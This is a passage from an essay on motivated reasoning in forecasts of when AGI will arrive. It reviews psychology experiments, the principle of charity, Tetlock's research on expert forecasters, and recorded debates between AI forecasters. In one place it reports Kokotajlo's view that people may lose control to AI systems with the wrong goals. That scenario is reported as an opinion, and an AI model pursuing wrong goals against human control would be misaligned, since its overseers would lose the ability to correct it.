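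About 1,500 participants read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as stronger materials and new medical treatments, and a paragraph on its risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated whether the risks or the benefits were greater on a four-point scale, where higher numbers favoured the benefits.

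Kahan and colleagues also measured people's cultural outlook with 30 questions about how society should be organised. They used the answers to classify each person as either an individualist or a communitarian, and as either a hierarch, who is comfortable with differences of rank, or an egalitarian, who is not. They expected individualists and hierarchs to play down the risks of new technology, because taking these risks seriously would justify limits on markets or challenge people in authority. They expected communitarians and egalitarians, who tend to distrust industry, to take the risks more seriously.

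The information made no difference to the overall average, which was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But this concealed movement in opposite directions:

| Group | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Both hierarchical and individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 |
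| Both egalitarian and communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 |

People who had roughly agreed about nanotechnology disagreed along familiar lines after reading two short paragraphs. John Gastil, one of the researchers, said in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change.

The experiment had the comparison group that the death penalty experiment lacked, so the information probably did cause the split. But the split was small, and the largest shift in any of these cultural groups was 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and make significance easier to reach. Even so, the divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level, the loosest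 they used, and Republicans and Democrats did not diverge significantly at all.

The cause of the split is also open to interpretation. Kahan and colleagues argued that people adjust their factual beliefs to fit their values, because it is easier to believe that something they find noble is also safe. But individualists and communitarians may differ in what they think happened with earlier technologies. Someone who believes that past warnings about chemicals or nuclear power turned out to be exaggerated has a reason to discount a new one, whatever they hope is true. In Kuhn and Lao's terms, most of these people were forming a first opinion rather than strengthening an existing one, since more than 80% of those who read only the definition had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before.

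A separate finding explains why the earlier polls were misleading. Among people who already knew about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. But these people were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which learning about nanotechnology can't explain. Kahan and colleagues concluded that knowledge and optimism went together partly because some people are both relaxed about risk and inclined to read about new technology. Similarly, when people who know a lot about AI forecast earlier AGI dates than people who know little, their knowledge may not be the only reason.

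### Skill with numbers

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether people who are good at handling evidence are less biased. They gave 1,111 people a problem that most people get wrong at first glance. For example, suppose that 200 of 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 80 of 100 patients who didn't use it. More people recovered with the cream, but their recovery rate was lower (67% compared with 80%), so the cream seems to do harm.

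Kahan and colleagues gave people numbers about a treatment for a rash, and those with high numeracy (skill with quantitative information) interpreted them much more accurately than the rest. When the researchers presented the same numbers as the results of a ban on carrying guns, answers became less accurate and politically polarised, most of all among the most numerate people. The researchers concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, accepting the misleading answer if it suited their politics and doing the arithmetic if it didn't.

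This result has not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment after publishing their analysis plan, and did not find clear evidence that bias increased with numeracy. If the original result were correct, it would suggest that technical ability does not protect AGI forecasters from bias.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made a more general objection, which also applies to the nanotechnology and death penalty experiments. A person who favours gun control usually also believes that it works. Evidence that it fails is therefore both unwelcome and unexpected, so an experiment that varies how welcome the evidence is also varies how surprising it is. As the Bayesian examples in the previous section showed, someone who cares only about the truth should also be more suspicious of a surprising result.

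Kahan and colleagues have a partial defence, because they asked people what a particular table showed, and the answer doesn't depend on whether gun control works in general. But people decide how carefully to check a calculation partly by whether the first answer looks right. A numerate person who expected the ban to reduce crime would have reason to recheck a table that seemed to show the opposite, even if they had no preference about guns.

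Thaler's uninformative messages avoid this problem because unwelcome messages are no more surprising than welcome ones. He found that people trusted politically welcome messages more on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change, racial discrimination and gun laws. This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the earlier experiments provide, but Thaler tested trust in anonymous messages, not how people weigh a complicated body of research.

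Researchers can also try to change people's motives without changing their beliefs. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) reduced biased judgement by affirming people's sense of their own worth. Affirmation gives people no information about the disputed question, so if it changes how they judge the evidence, their earlier beliefs can't have been the whole cause of the bias. Cohen and colleagues concluded that people resist persuasion partly to protect their identity.

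### Wishful forecasts

The experiments described above concern facts about the present or past, but AGI forecasts concern the future, where people might find it easier to believe what they hope. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) combined the results of many experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it. They found a consistent effect in one kind of game, where people know how many cards in a deck are marked and guess whether the next one drawn will be marked. People predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. Outside this game, they found surprisingly little good evidence that desire alone raises expectations.

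Guessing a card also differs from giving a considered probability, which is closer to what AGI forecasters do. Someone who must answer yes or no when the chances are nearly even loses little accuracy by picking the answer they would enjoy, but might still give an accurate probability if asked for one.

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) found stronger evidence outside the laboratory. They asked American football fans to predict games each week of the 2008 season. The fans knew the sport well, could earn money for accuracy, and learned within days whether they were right. The fans still overrated their favourite teams' chances, and the bias was as large after four months as after four weeks.

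Fans also know more about their own team than about others, and that alone could make its strengths seem more important. Massey and colleagues therefore separated desire from other causes by using differences in how much fans liked each team and in which teams were playing. They concluded that desire caused much of the optimism.

If sports fans don't learn from months of prompt feedback, AGI forecasters, who get almost none, are unlikely to do better. But the comparison is weaker for AI researchers with mixed motives, who don't have one clearly preferred outcome as fans do.

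### How far facts move people

If motivated reasoning were strong, people committed to a view would be hard to persuade with evidence. Psychologists have long argued about whether this resistance is found mainly among conservatives, mainly among people at both political extremes, or equally among everyone. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together supporters of all three views to design a test they all considered fair.

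The group spent much of its effort agreeing on what to measure. It listed 44 measures of rigidity that psychologists had used, and the only one nobody objected to was how far people change their minds when given evidence. The group then tested 52 political statements and 46 information sources on 2,012 people, and chose statements that were balanced between left and right and sources that both sides trusted.

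In the main studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of several statements from 0 to 100. For example, some rated the claim that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants then read that university research supported the statement and rated it again.

Between 54% and 68% of people moved towards the evidence, depending on the statement. Conservatives moved slightly less than liberals (17.7 points compared with 20.4 in the first study, and 12.8 compared with 14.7 in the second). People with more extreme politics also moved slightly less than moderates. A typical difference in ideology or extremity changed how far people moved by no more than about 1.5 points.

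Between 11% and 25% of people moved away from the evidence. This could be ordinary variation rather than backlash, because people who rate the same statement twice on a 100-point scale seldom give exactly the same number. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed a group who rated the statements twice and read nothing in between. Bowes and colleagues acknowledged that some of the movement towards the evidence could come from people giving the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

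The study also did not settle the dispute that prompted it. The researchers agreed on the size and direction of every effect, but noted that one camp could reasonably read the results as evidence that conservatives are more rigid, and another as evidence that there is no real difference. They now disagreed about how large an effect must be to matter, which more data of the same kind would not resolve.

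Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since psychologists often say that people believe them because they want to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy they believed in or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. Each person then had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which had been told to argue against the belief using facts.

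The 506 people with a conspiracy belief became about 10 points less confident on a 100-point scale, and the 449 with another unsupported belief became about 5 points less confident. The effect was about the same whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to an expert. Boissin and colleagues concluded that the facts caused the drop in confidence. On this view, believers often resist correction because general rebuttals don't answer their particular reasons.

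Most believers were still fairly confident after a ten-point drop, since they had started at around 85. They also gave their second rating straight after the conversation, when they might have wanted to seem open-minded. However, Boissin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers in which the effect lasted. The results show that people with strong motives can still respond to evidence, but those motives may still have weakened its effect, because the same facts might have moved a neutral person much further.

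### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair as a remedy for bias assumes that they can tell when they are being unfair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried a more specific instruction in two experiments, one of which used the death penalty materials. They told some people to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result. They told others only to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

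Asking people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than asking them to be fair. Materials that brought the opposite possibility to mind also reduced it, even without the instruction. Lord and colleagues therefore attributed much of the bias to a failure to think of alternatives, which is easier to fix than a wish to reach a certain conclusion. This fits Kunda's point that accuracy goals help only when people have a better method available.

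AGI forecasters could apply the same question to a new benchmark result. A sceptic who dismisses a high score because the test covers only software could ask whether they would have raised the same objection to a low score. An enthusiast who accepts the high score could ask whether they would have blamed the test for a low one. The answers would be most useful if forecasters wrote them down before seeing the result, since it is easy to imagine afterwards that they would have been consistent.

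### From volunteers to AGI forecasters

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of online panels who answered political questions for small payments. AGI forecasters differ from them in ways that could weaken or strengthen motivated reasoning.

AI researchers have much more at stake in their forecasts than volunteers do in experiments on motivated reasoning. A volunteer loses nothing by misjudging a death penalty study, and may enjoy siding with their party. A researcher who is badly wrong about AI can waste years on the wrong project, so they have a better reason to get it right. But their salary, shares or reputation may also depend on one answer, and few volunteers have such a strong motive to favour a particular conclusion.

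Experts' knowledge also makes motivated reasoning harder to detect. Even when lay people judge a short summary of a study, it is difficult to separate the effects of their prior beliefs from those of their motives. An AI researcher may have spent years learning which benchmarks fail and why, and so has better reasons than a lay person to doubt an unwelcome result. If experts show a larger bias in how they rate evidence, it could therefore come from their greater knowledge rather than stronger motives.

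The effects in these experiments are small, but they could compound into a large effect on forecasts of AGI dates. Suppose two forecasters start out in agreement and read the same evidence, but each piece moves one slightly too far towards early AGI and the other slightly too far away from it. If the motive factor is 1.2 for the first and 1/1.2 for the second, each piece of evidence multiplies the ratio between their odds by 1.44. After nine pieces, the first forecaster's odds are almost 27 times the second's, which is close to the gap between the enthusiast at 60% and the sceptic at 5%.

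An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show whether distortions build up like this. The football fans' optimism did not grow over the season, but each game was a new question that the final score settled within hours. People who read about AGI for years get no comparable feedback to stop a bias from accumulating.

Experimenters also give everyone the same evidence, whereas forecasters choose what to read and whom to talk to. Kahan and colleagues expected people to divide more sharply outside the laboratory, where they would pick information that matched their outlook. Someone who mostly follows AI company researchers and someone who mostly follows their critics will see different evidence, so they could disagree widely even if both judged it without bias.

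## Charitable interpretation and misjudged opponents

Forecasters who follow different sources often learn second-hand what the other side thinks. They may then accuse an opponent of bias over a forecast that the opponent never made.

### Davidson's principle of charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson studied the hardest case of understanding other people, in which an interpreter has to learn a speaker's language without a dictionary or translator. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates this with a speaker who says "Gavagai!" when a rabbit runs past. Whether the speaker says this depends on what the word means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. The speaker might mean "rabbit" and believe he sees one, or mean "dinner" and believe he is about to catch it.

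The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker believes what she would believe in his place. If she can see a rabbit, she supposes that he believes there is a rabbit, and that this is probably what he means. She also assumes that his beliefs are broadly consistent, because otherwise she could not use one sentence to work out another. Philosophers call these two assumptions the principle of charity. Davidson thought the name misleading, since the interpreter makes them out of necessity rather than kindness. If she supposed that he was wrong about nearly everything and constantly contradicted himself, she could not give his words any meaning.

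Davidson held that people who share a language rely on the same assumptions. When someone says "AGI will arrive by 2030", the statement depends on what they mean by AGI and what they believe about the future. A listener who finds the date absurd may be wrong about either. Davidson's mentor, W. V. Quine, advised translators that a statement that seems startlingly false probably reflects a hidden difference in language.

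Even a charitable interpreter should attribute a false belief to a speaker if what she knows about his life makes that belief likely. For example, someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may really believe that chatbots can't do long division.

The principle of charity also cannot show that a forecaster is free of motivated reasoning. Davidson argued that speakers must be right about most things, but most of anyone's beliefs concern ordinary matters, such as what a computer is or whether offices have desks. A forecaster can be right about thousands of these and still be forty years off about when AGI will arrive, whether their reasoning was good or bad.

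### Strong arguments and faithful summaries

People who ask for charity in a debate often want something different from what Davidson described. Lander University's *The Principle of Charity* tells philosophy students to set aside their own beliefs and understand a view in its strongest and most persuasive form before judging it. People in online debates call this steelmanning, the opposite of attacking a straw man.

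In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed another exercise, the ideological Turing test. Alan Turing had suggested testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. In Caplan's version, a person answers questions as if they held their opponents' view, and people who do hold it try to pick out the impostor. Someone who passes can state the view in a way that its holders accept as their own.

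Suppose a sceptic says that AGI is decades away because language models "only predict the next word". A listener following Davidson would try to find out what the sceptic means, perhaps that models have no goals or that they cannot learn from experience. Someone steelmanning the sceptic might drop the remark and argue that current training methods work best on tasks where success is easy to check. That is a better argument, but the sceptic may never have thought of it. A person taking Caplan's test would have to keep the remark and explain why sceptics find it convincing.

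Caplan's ideological Turing test, in which people try to pass as supporters of a view they reject, is the best check on whether they understand their opponents, though a good mimic might pass with little understanding. Passing also does not require sympathy for the view, and opposed forecasters have been able to summarise each other's arguments without coming to agree.

### Why people misread their opponents

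One obstacle to charity is that people notice bias more easily in others than in themselves. For *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described common biases to students and to travellers at San Francisco airport, and asked how much they and other people showed each one. On average, both groups thought they were less biased than others. In another experiment, the researchers told students who had rated themselves as better than average that most people overrate themselves. Even so, 63% said their own ratings had been accurate, and another 13% said they had been too modest.

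Pronin and her colleagues attributed the difference to the evidence people use. To check themselves for bias, people search their thoughts for a wish to reach a certain answer, and usually find none. They can't search other people's thoughts, so they judge others by their conclusions and by what they stand to gain. An AI researcher who owns shares in their employer may sincerely find no financial motive behind their early AGI forecast, while a critic has only the forecast and the shares to judge by.

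In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin (2008) found that participants tended to see people who disagreed with them as biased, and that those who saw more bias favoured more hostile responses. To test whether seeing bias caused the hostility, they prompted some participants to see an opponent as biased, and these participants responded more aggressively. People in turn judged those who responded aggressively to be more biased and less deserving of cooperation. Kennedy and Pronin described this as a spiral, in which each side's suspicion leads to hostility that makes the other side more suspicious.

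Arguments about AI can easily start such a spiral. In *Why Can't We Just Tell it to Behave?*, Berlinski suspected that her opponent refused to grasp her point about AI risk because he found one of the ideas involved threatening. He could not disprove this by arguing further, since a threatened person would do the same.

People also exaggerate how far apart the two sides are. For *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (1995), Robert Robinson, Dacher Keltner and colleagues asked people on both sides of the American abortion debate for their own views and for their guesses about what each side thought. They also asked liberals and conservatives about a racial attack in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. The sides differed less than their members supposed. People overestimated how extreme both sides were, including their own, and tended to think that they themselves were less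 driven by ideology than their allies.

A reader of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar mistake about AI. Patel had written an essay explaining why he expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 2030. The reader used AI in a real job, saw nothing like what Patel described, and guessed that Patel did not use it in one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that he used AI daily and had been arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. The two largely agreed about how today's models perform at work, but the reader had inferred from Patel's forecast that he was unaware of their faults.

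*Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of the motives people attribute to each other, with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants said that their own group took part in the conflict more out of love for its members than out of hatred for the other side, but said the reverse about their opponents. This difference shrank when the researchers offered Americans money for accuracy, so people can judge their opponents' motives more carefully than they usually do.

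The studies by Waytz and colleagues do not show whose account of the motives was wrong. Each group may have judged its own motives too kindly as well as the other's too harshly. The same is true of AGI forecasters who say they follow the evidence while their opponents follow money or fear. Arguments about AGI dates are much milder than the conflicts in those studies, so the distortions may be smaller.

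### Experts' guesses about their colleagues

Experts on AI can misjudge one another even when they are not in conflict. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people about when someone will create a digital mind, defined as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Digital minds are distinct from AGI, and 89% of participants thought they were unlikely to come first. Participants gave their own probability that digital minds would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer of people in their field. Their pay depended partly on how accurate these guesses were.

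| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI research and policy experts underestimated their colleagues by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant error. The forecasters overestimated by almost as much, but there were only seven of them.

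Caviola and Saad offered four possible explanations for the underestimates. Participants may have believed they had special information or insight that made them more confident than their peers. They may have thought other people were generally too cautious. Some experts who expect digital minds soon may keep quiet for fear of what colleagues will say, which would make their view seem rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds soon, and participants may not have allowed for this when they guessed.

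Experts keeping quiet would matter most for the AGI debate, because people who know their colleagues only by what they say in public would be wrong about how much disagreement there is. But the survey better supports the explanation that it attracted an unusual group. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups, and warned that their sample probably contained too many people who find digital minds plausible. They also cited a larger and more representative survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. If that estimate is typical, a guess of 32% by 2040 may have been reasonable for AI researchers in general and wrong only about the 18 who took part.

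The table also suggests a simpler explanation. The five groups' average guesses are all between 30% and 42%, while their actual medians range from 15% to 50.5%. People who don't know their colleagues' views may guess near the middle, which is too low for a confident group and too high for a doubtful one. If so, the AI experts had no particular misconception about their field. Either way, participants were guessing the views of people in their own field, so the result does not show how well AGI forecasters understand the opposing camp.

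### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026, Patel recorded a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower progress. Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected a debate, but that the two agreed much more than he had thought they would.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at about 20% and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both thought this was not a huge difference, and that the world needed a serious plan on either estimate.

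The odds support them to some extent. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is even odds, so Kokotajlo's odds are at least four times Erdil's. The enthusiast and the sceptic in the earlier benchmark example started with odds that differed by a factor of 28.5. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise Erdil's probability from 20% to 69% if he accepted that they were that strong.

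Erdil also traced their disagreement to how likely each thought a "software-only singularity" was. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI research without more computing power or new data from the outside world. Better systems use the same resources more efficiently, which produces still better systems, until perhaps ten years of progress take place in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo expected full automation of AI research, probably followed by rapid acceleration.

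Even with both men present, Patel misdescribed one of them, introducing Kokotajlo as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think everyone would probably be dead that soon, but that people would probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless AI companies slowed down substantially. Patel had left out the condition and replaced loss of control with mass death. Changes like these make a forecaster easier to dismiss as an alarmist.

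Erdil's views are easy to misread too. The first part of Patel's earlier interview with him and a colleague is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". By November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040. He may have changed his mind, or "AGI" and "full automation" may refer to different events. But anyone who remembered only the title might not have guessed that he gave a one-in-five chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029.

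One friendly conversation is weak evidence about the wider dispute. People who agree to talk for over an hour on a podcast may be less opposed than those who refuse. Also, Patel, who was the one surprised, expects superintelligence by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge of how far apart the two sides are.

### One set of beliefs, three dates

Sometimes two forecasters find that they have no disagreement about dates at all. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set out his forecasts after an argument with someone who had misinterpreted them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2034. He then made separate forecasts of how long other changes would take after that:

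- AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields: a 50% chance within four years
- AI actually doing at least half of knowledge-work jobs: a 50% chance within ten years

Suppose an engineer and an economist both accept all these estimates. The engineer uses "AGI" for AI that could do most knowledge work, and says 2034. The economist studies employment, uses "AGI" for AI that has taken over half of these jobs, and says about 2044. A physicist who thinks AI must surpass Einstein to count as AGI might say about 2038. (Adding medians gives only a rough date. If the delays are independent and some could be very long, the true medians would be somewhat later.)

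Suppose an engineer forecasts AGI by 2034 and an economist forecasts it by about 2044. The engineer may think the economist is ignoring the latest models, and the economist may think the engineer has fallen for company marketing. But the engineer is predicting when AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the economist is predicting when it will actually be doing half of them. If they answered each other's question, they would find that they already agree, and neither would have a reason to look for a motive behind the ten-year gap.

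### The limits of charity

The economist might instead have meant that AI will be unable to do most knowledge work until 2044. A listener who knows that definitions vary could wrongly assume that the economist was talking about employment, and so miss a real ten-year disagreement. The listener could check by asking what the economist expects in 2038. If the economist meant employment, they would expect AI to be able to do the work by then but not yet be doing most of it, whereas if they meant ability, they would expect AI to be unable to do much of the work.

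Kokotajlo and Erdil may also have been too generous in describing the gap between 20% and more than 50% as modest, since a gap that size can lead two people to want opposite things from governments. Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development, whereas someone who expects to lose control of AI within a few years has a strong reason to want a pause now. The two also disagreed about how well powerful AI would treat people, and about how much to infer from current systems mostly seeming nice.

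Charity is less useful when someone is not saying what they believe. Davidson's interpreter starts from sentences that the speaker holds true, but a strategic reporter's public forecast may not be one of them. A charitable listener would then be trying to make sense of a belief that the speaker does not hold. Daily Philosophy's *What to Do When People Talk #$!!~#* concedes that charity is not guaranteed to expose falsehoods, but argues that shouting at an opponent is no better. A listener who suspects strategic reporting therefore needs other evidence, such as whether a company that predicts AGI in 2028 signs contracts that would make sense only if AGI came much later.

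Steelmanning can also replace a person's view with a better one. The sceptic who said that models only predict the next word may have concluded that models would never discover new mathematics. The helper's improved argument, that models do best where success is easy to check, gives reason to expect rapid progress in mathematics. If models then prove important new theorems, this would refute the sceptic's argument but not the helper's. Anyone who remembers only the improved version will wrongly credit the sceptic with predicting this progress.

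The same substitution can make motivated reasoning harder to spot. Kunda's motivated reasoners need a justification for the conclusion they want, and a generous opponent who supplies one can no longer tell whether they would have found one themselves.

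## How experts in other fields forecast and revise their beliefs

Nobody can yet check an AGI forecast against the arrival of AGI. In other fields, researchers have recorded experts' predictions, waited for the outcomes, and seen who was right and how people behaved when they were wrong.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting such records for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk he gave, reports 28,000 forecasts about international affairs by 284 experts. The bookseller Herder gives 82,000, perhaps because experts usually divided 100% among three possible outcomes and this figure counts each probability separately.

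Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance actually happen. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who knows that 5% of countries have a coup each year, and gives every country a 5% chance, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a stable country from an unstable one.

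On average, the experts Tetlock studied forecast only slightly better than random guessing. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that simple rules that assumed the future would resemble the recent past were more accurate than the experts, and statistical models were more accurate by a wide margin. Knowing more about a subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock called this overconfidence the book's major finding in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

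Tetlock then looked for traits that set the better forecasters apart. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, what distinguished them was their style of thinking, not their backgrounds or achievements. Using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called some experts hedgehogs, who know one big thing and use it to explain everything, and others foxes, who know many small things and combine them. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. They put more effort into reconciling conflicting ideas and more readily saw the case for an outcome they didn't expect. A hedgehog with a powerful theory can find a reason to expect almost any event to turn out as the theory implies, and so becomes overconfident.

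### Bets on their own theories

Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock measured this with what he called reputational bets, in which experts stated how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an outcome would be if that view was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. These answers imply a likelihood ratio, so Tetlock could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the experts should change their confidence once they knew the outcome, and compare that with how much they actually changed it.

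Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives some reform an 80% chance of passing, while the rival theory gives it 40%. If the reform fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so the expert's confidence should fall to 57%. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that surprised foxes lowered their confidence by about 59% of the prescribed amount, and surprised hedgehogs by 19%. At those rates, a fox in this example would end up about 67% confident and a hedgehog about 76%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

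These bets avoid a weakness of most experiments on motivated reasoning. Tetlock used the priors and likelihoods that the hedgehogs themselves had given, so different priors or a belief that the evidence was weak can't explain their results. But the gap between foxes and hedgehogs still doesn't prove a motive, because people underreact to strong evidence even when they have no stake in the answer. Experts may also learn details from an event that the bet didn't cover. A reform that fails by a single vote is weaker evidence against the theory than one that nobody supports, so after a narrow defeat an expert should revise their beliefs less than the bet prescribes.

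Misremembering their forecasts can also make experts less likely to revise their beliefs. Many claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, and people who remember half expecting a surprise see little reason to change their minds. Foxes were less prone to this error too.

### Defences after a miss

Experts whose predictions had failed often argued that their theory was still sound. CXO Advisory's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book lists three of their defences: the timing was off, it was a close call, or they had bad luck. They also argued that the conditions for their forecast had not been met. The AGI examples below are invented.

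One defence of a failed forecast is that its conditions were not met. Suppose an enthusiast predicts AGI by 2029, then explains in 2030 that she had assumed companies would keep building data centres at the same pace, but a shortage of electricity stopped them. This is a fair defence if she stated the condition in advance. If she gave AGI by 2029 a 70% chance without stating any conditions, she should already have allowed for shortages in that estimate.

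Experts whose forecasts fail may defend them as almost right. Suppose a sceptic predicts that no AI will complete a month-long engineering project by 2028, and one does. He says that it only just succeeded and would have failed with a slightly different project. He may be correct, but he should then be equally ready to say that some of his successful predictions nearly failed. Tetlock doubted that experts are so even-handed. His 1998 paper on such defences, listed in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, is subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right".

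**Only the timing was off.** Another enthusiast predicts AGI by 2028, and when 2028 passes she says 2030. She has conceded that her forecast was wrong, since it was about timing, but she may still be reasoning well. If her theory gives AGI an even chance of arriving in any two-year period, given that it hasn't arrived already, her median date will always be two years away.

However, her theory also implies only a 1 in 16 chance of eight years passing without AGI. If she began 80% confident in her theory, and her only alternative was one in which AGI could not arrive in that time, she should now be 20% confident in it. If she is still 80% confident, she is using the timing defence to avoid learning from her mistakes.

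In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock described another defence, in which people admit they were wrong but call it the right mistake to make. For example, a campaigner whose AGI date has passed might say that warning people too early was better than warning them too late. That could be a good reason for having spoken out, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Someone who chose the date for its effect on the public was reporting strategically.

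Tetlock added that hedgehogs usually belong to political or theoretical movements, whose members help them think of excuses. AGI forecasters on both sides have such supporters. When a prediction fails, a forecaster who can't think of a good excuse may find several on social media the same day.

### Small and frequent updates

Tetlock's later research found people who were much better at revising their forecasts. He helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events and could change them until the outcome was known.

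Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed forecasts by 515 of these volunteers on 481 questions, half of which were open for 81 days or less. They measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

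The average volunteer made one forecast on each question and revised it once, by about 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, who came from the top 2% of each season, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. Atanasov and colleagues tested whether these habits predict accuracy by measuring how each volunteer updated on a random half of the questions and how accurate they were on the other half. People who made small, frequent updates were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, and people who made large, infrequent ones were about half a standard deviation less accurate.

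People who made small updates were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that taking smaller steps makes a forecaster more accurate. Frequent updaters started out no better than others but improved as they took in more news. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each update had been 20–30% larger, the final forecasts became 0.3% more accurate on average, which suggests that the volunteers' updates were, if anything, a little too small.

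Augenblick and Rabin's finding that tournament volunteers revised their forecasts more than the new information justified doesn't necessarily contradict this, because forecasts can swing back and forth too much while a question is open and still end up too close to the middle.

Hedgehogs who barely changed their beliefs after losing a bet were therefore not using the superforecasters' method. Volunteers who often re-entered the same forecast instead of changing it tended to be less accurate.

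There is better evidence that people can learn to revise their beliefs well. The project randomly assigned about half the volunteers to an hour of training in skills such as finding base rates (how often similar events have happened before). Scientific American reports that the trained group was more accurate than the rest and made smaller, more frequent updates. The training was meant to improve accuracy in general and did not teach a particular pattern of updating.

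The tournament shows how people revise their forecasts when they mostly want to be right. Volunteers could see their scores and rankings, and few had anything to gain from a particular outcome. Atanasov and colleagues noted that the questions covered many subjects outside the United States, which may have left little room for American political loyalties. AI researchers forecasting their own field are in a very different position.

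Atanasov and colleagues suggested that how forecasters update their predictions could help identify the skilled ones on questions that take many years to resolve, including questions about disruptive technologies. That would be useful for AGI forecasts, but they tested the idea on questions that mostly closed within months. Someone who changes their probability of AGI by 2040 every week may be following the evidence closely or just following the mood of their colleagues, and it will be years before anyone can tell which by scoring the forecasts. People can also fake the pattern once they know that small, frequent updates look skilful.

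### Different teams, same data

A forecaster's job or politics may be related to their conclusions because it affects what they know. One way to rule this out is to give everyone the same data. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which 158 social scientists, working in 71 teams, first said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Each team then used the same surveys to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes.

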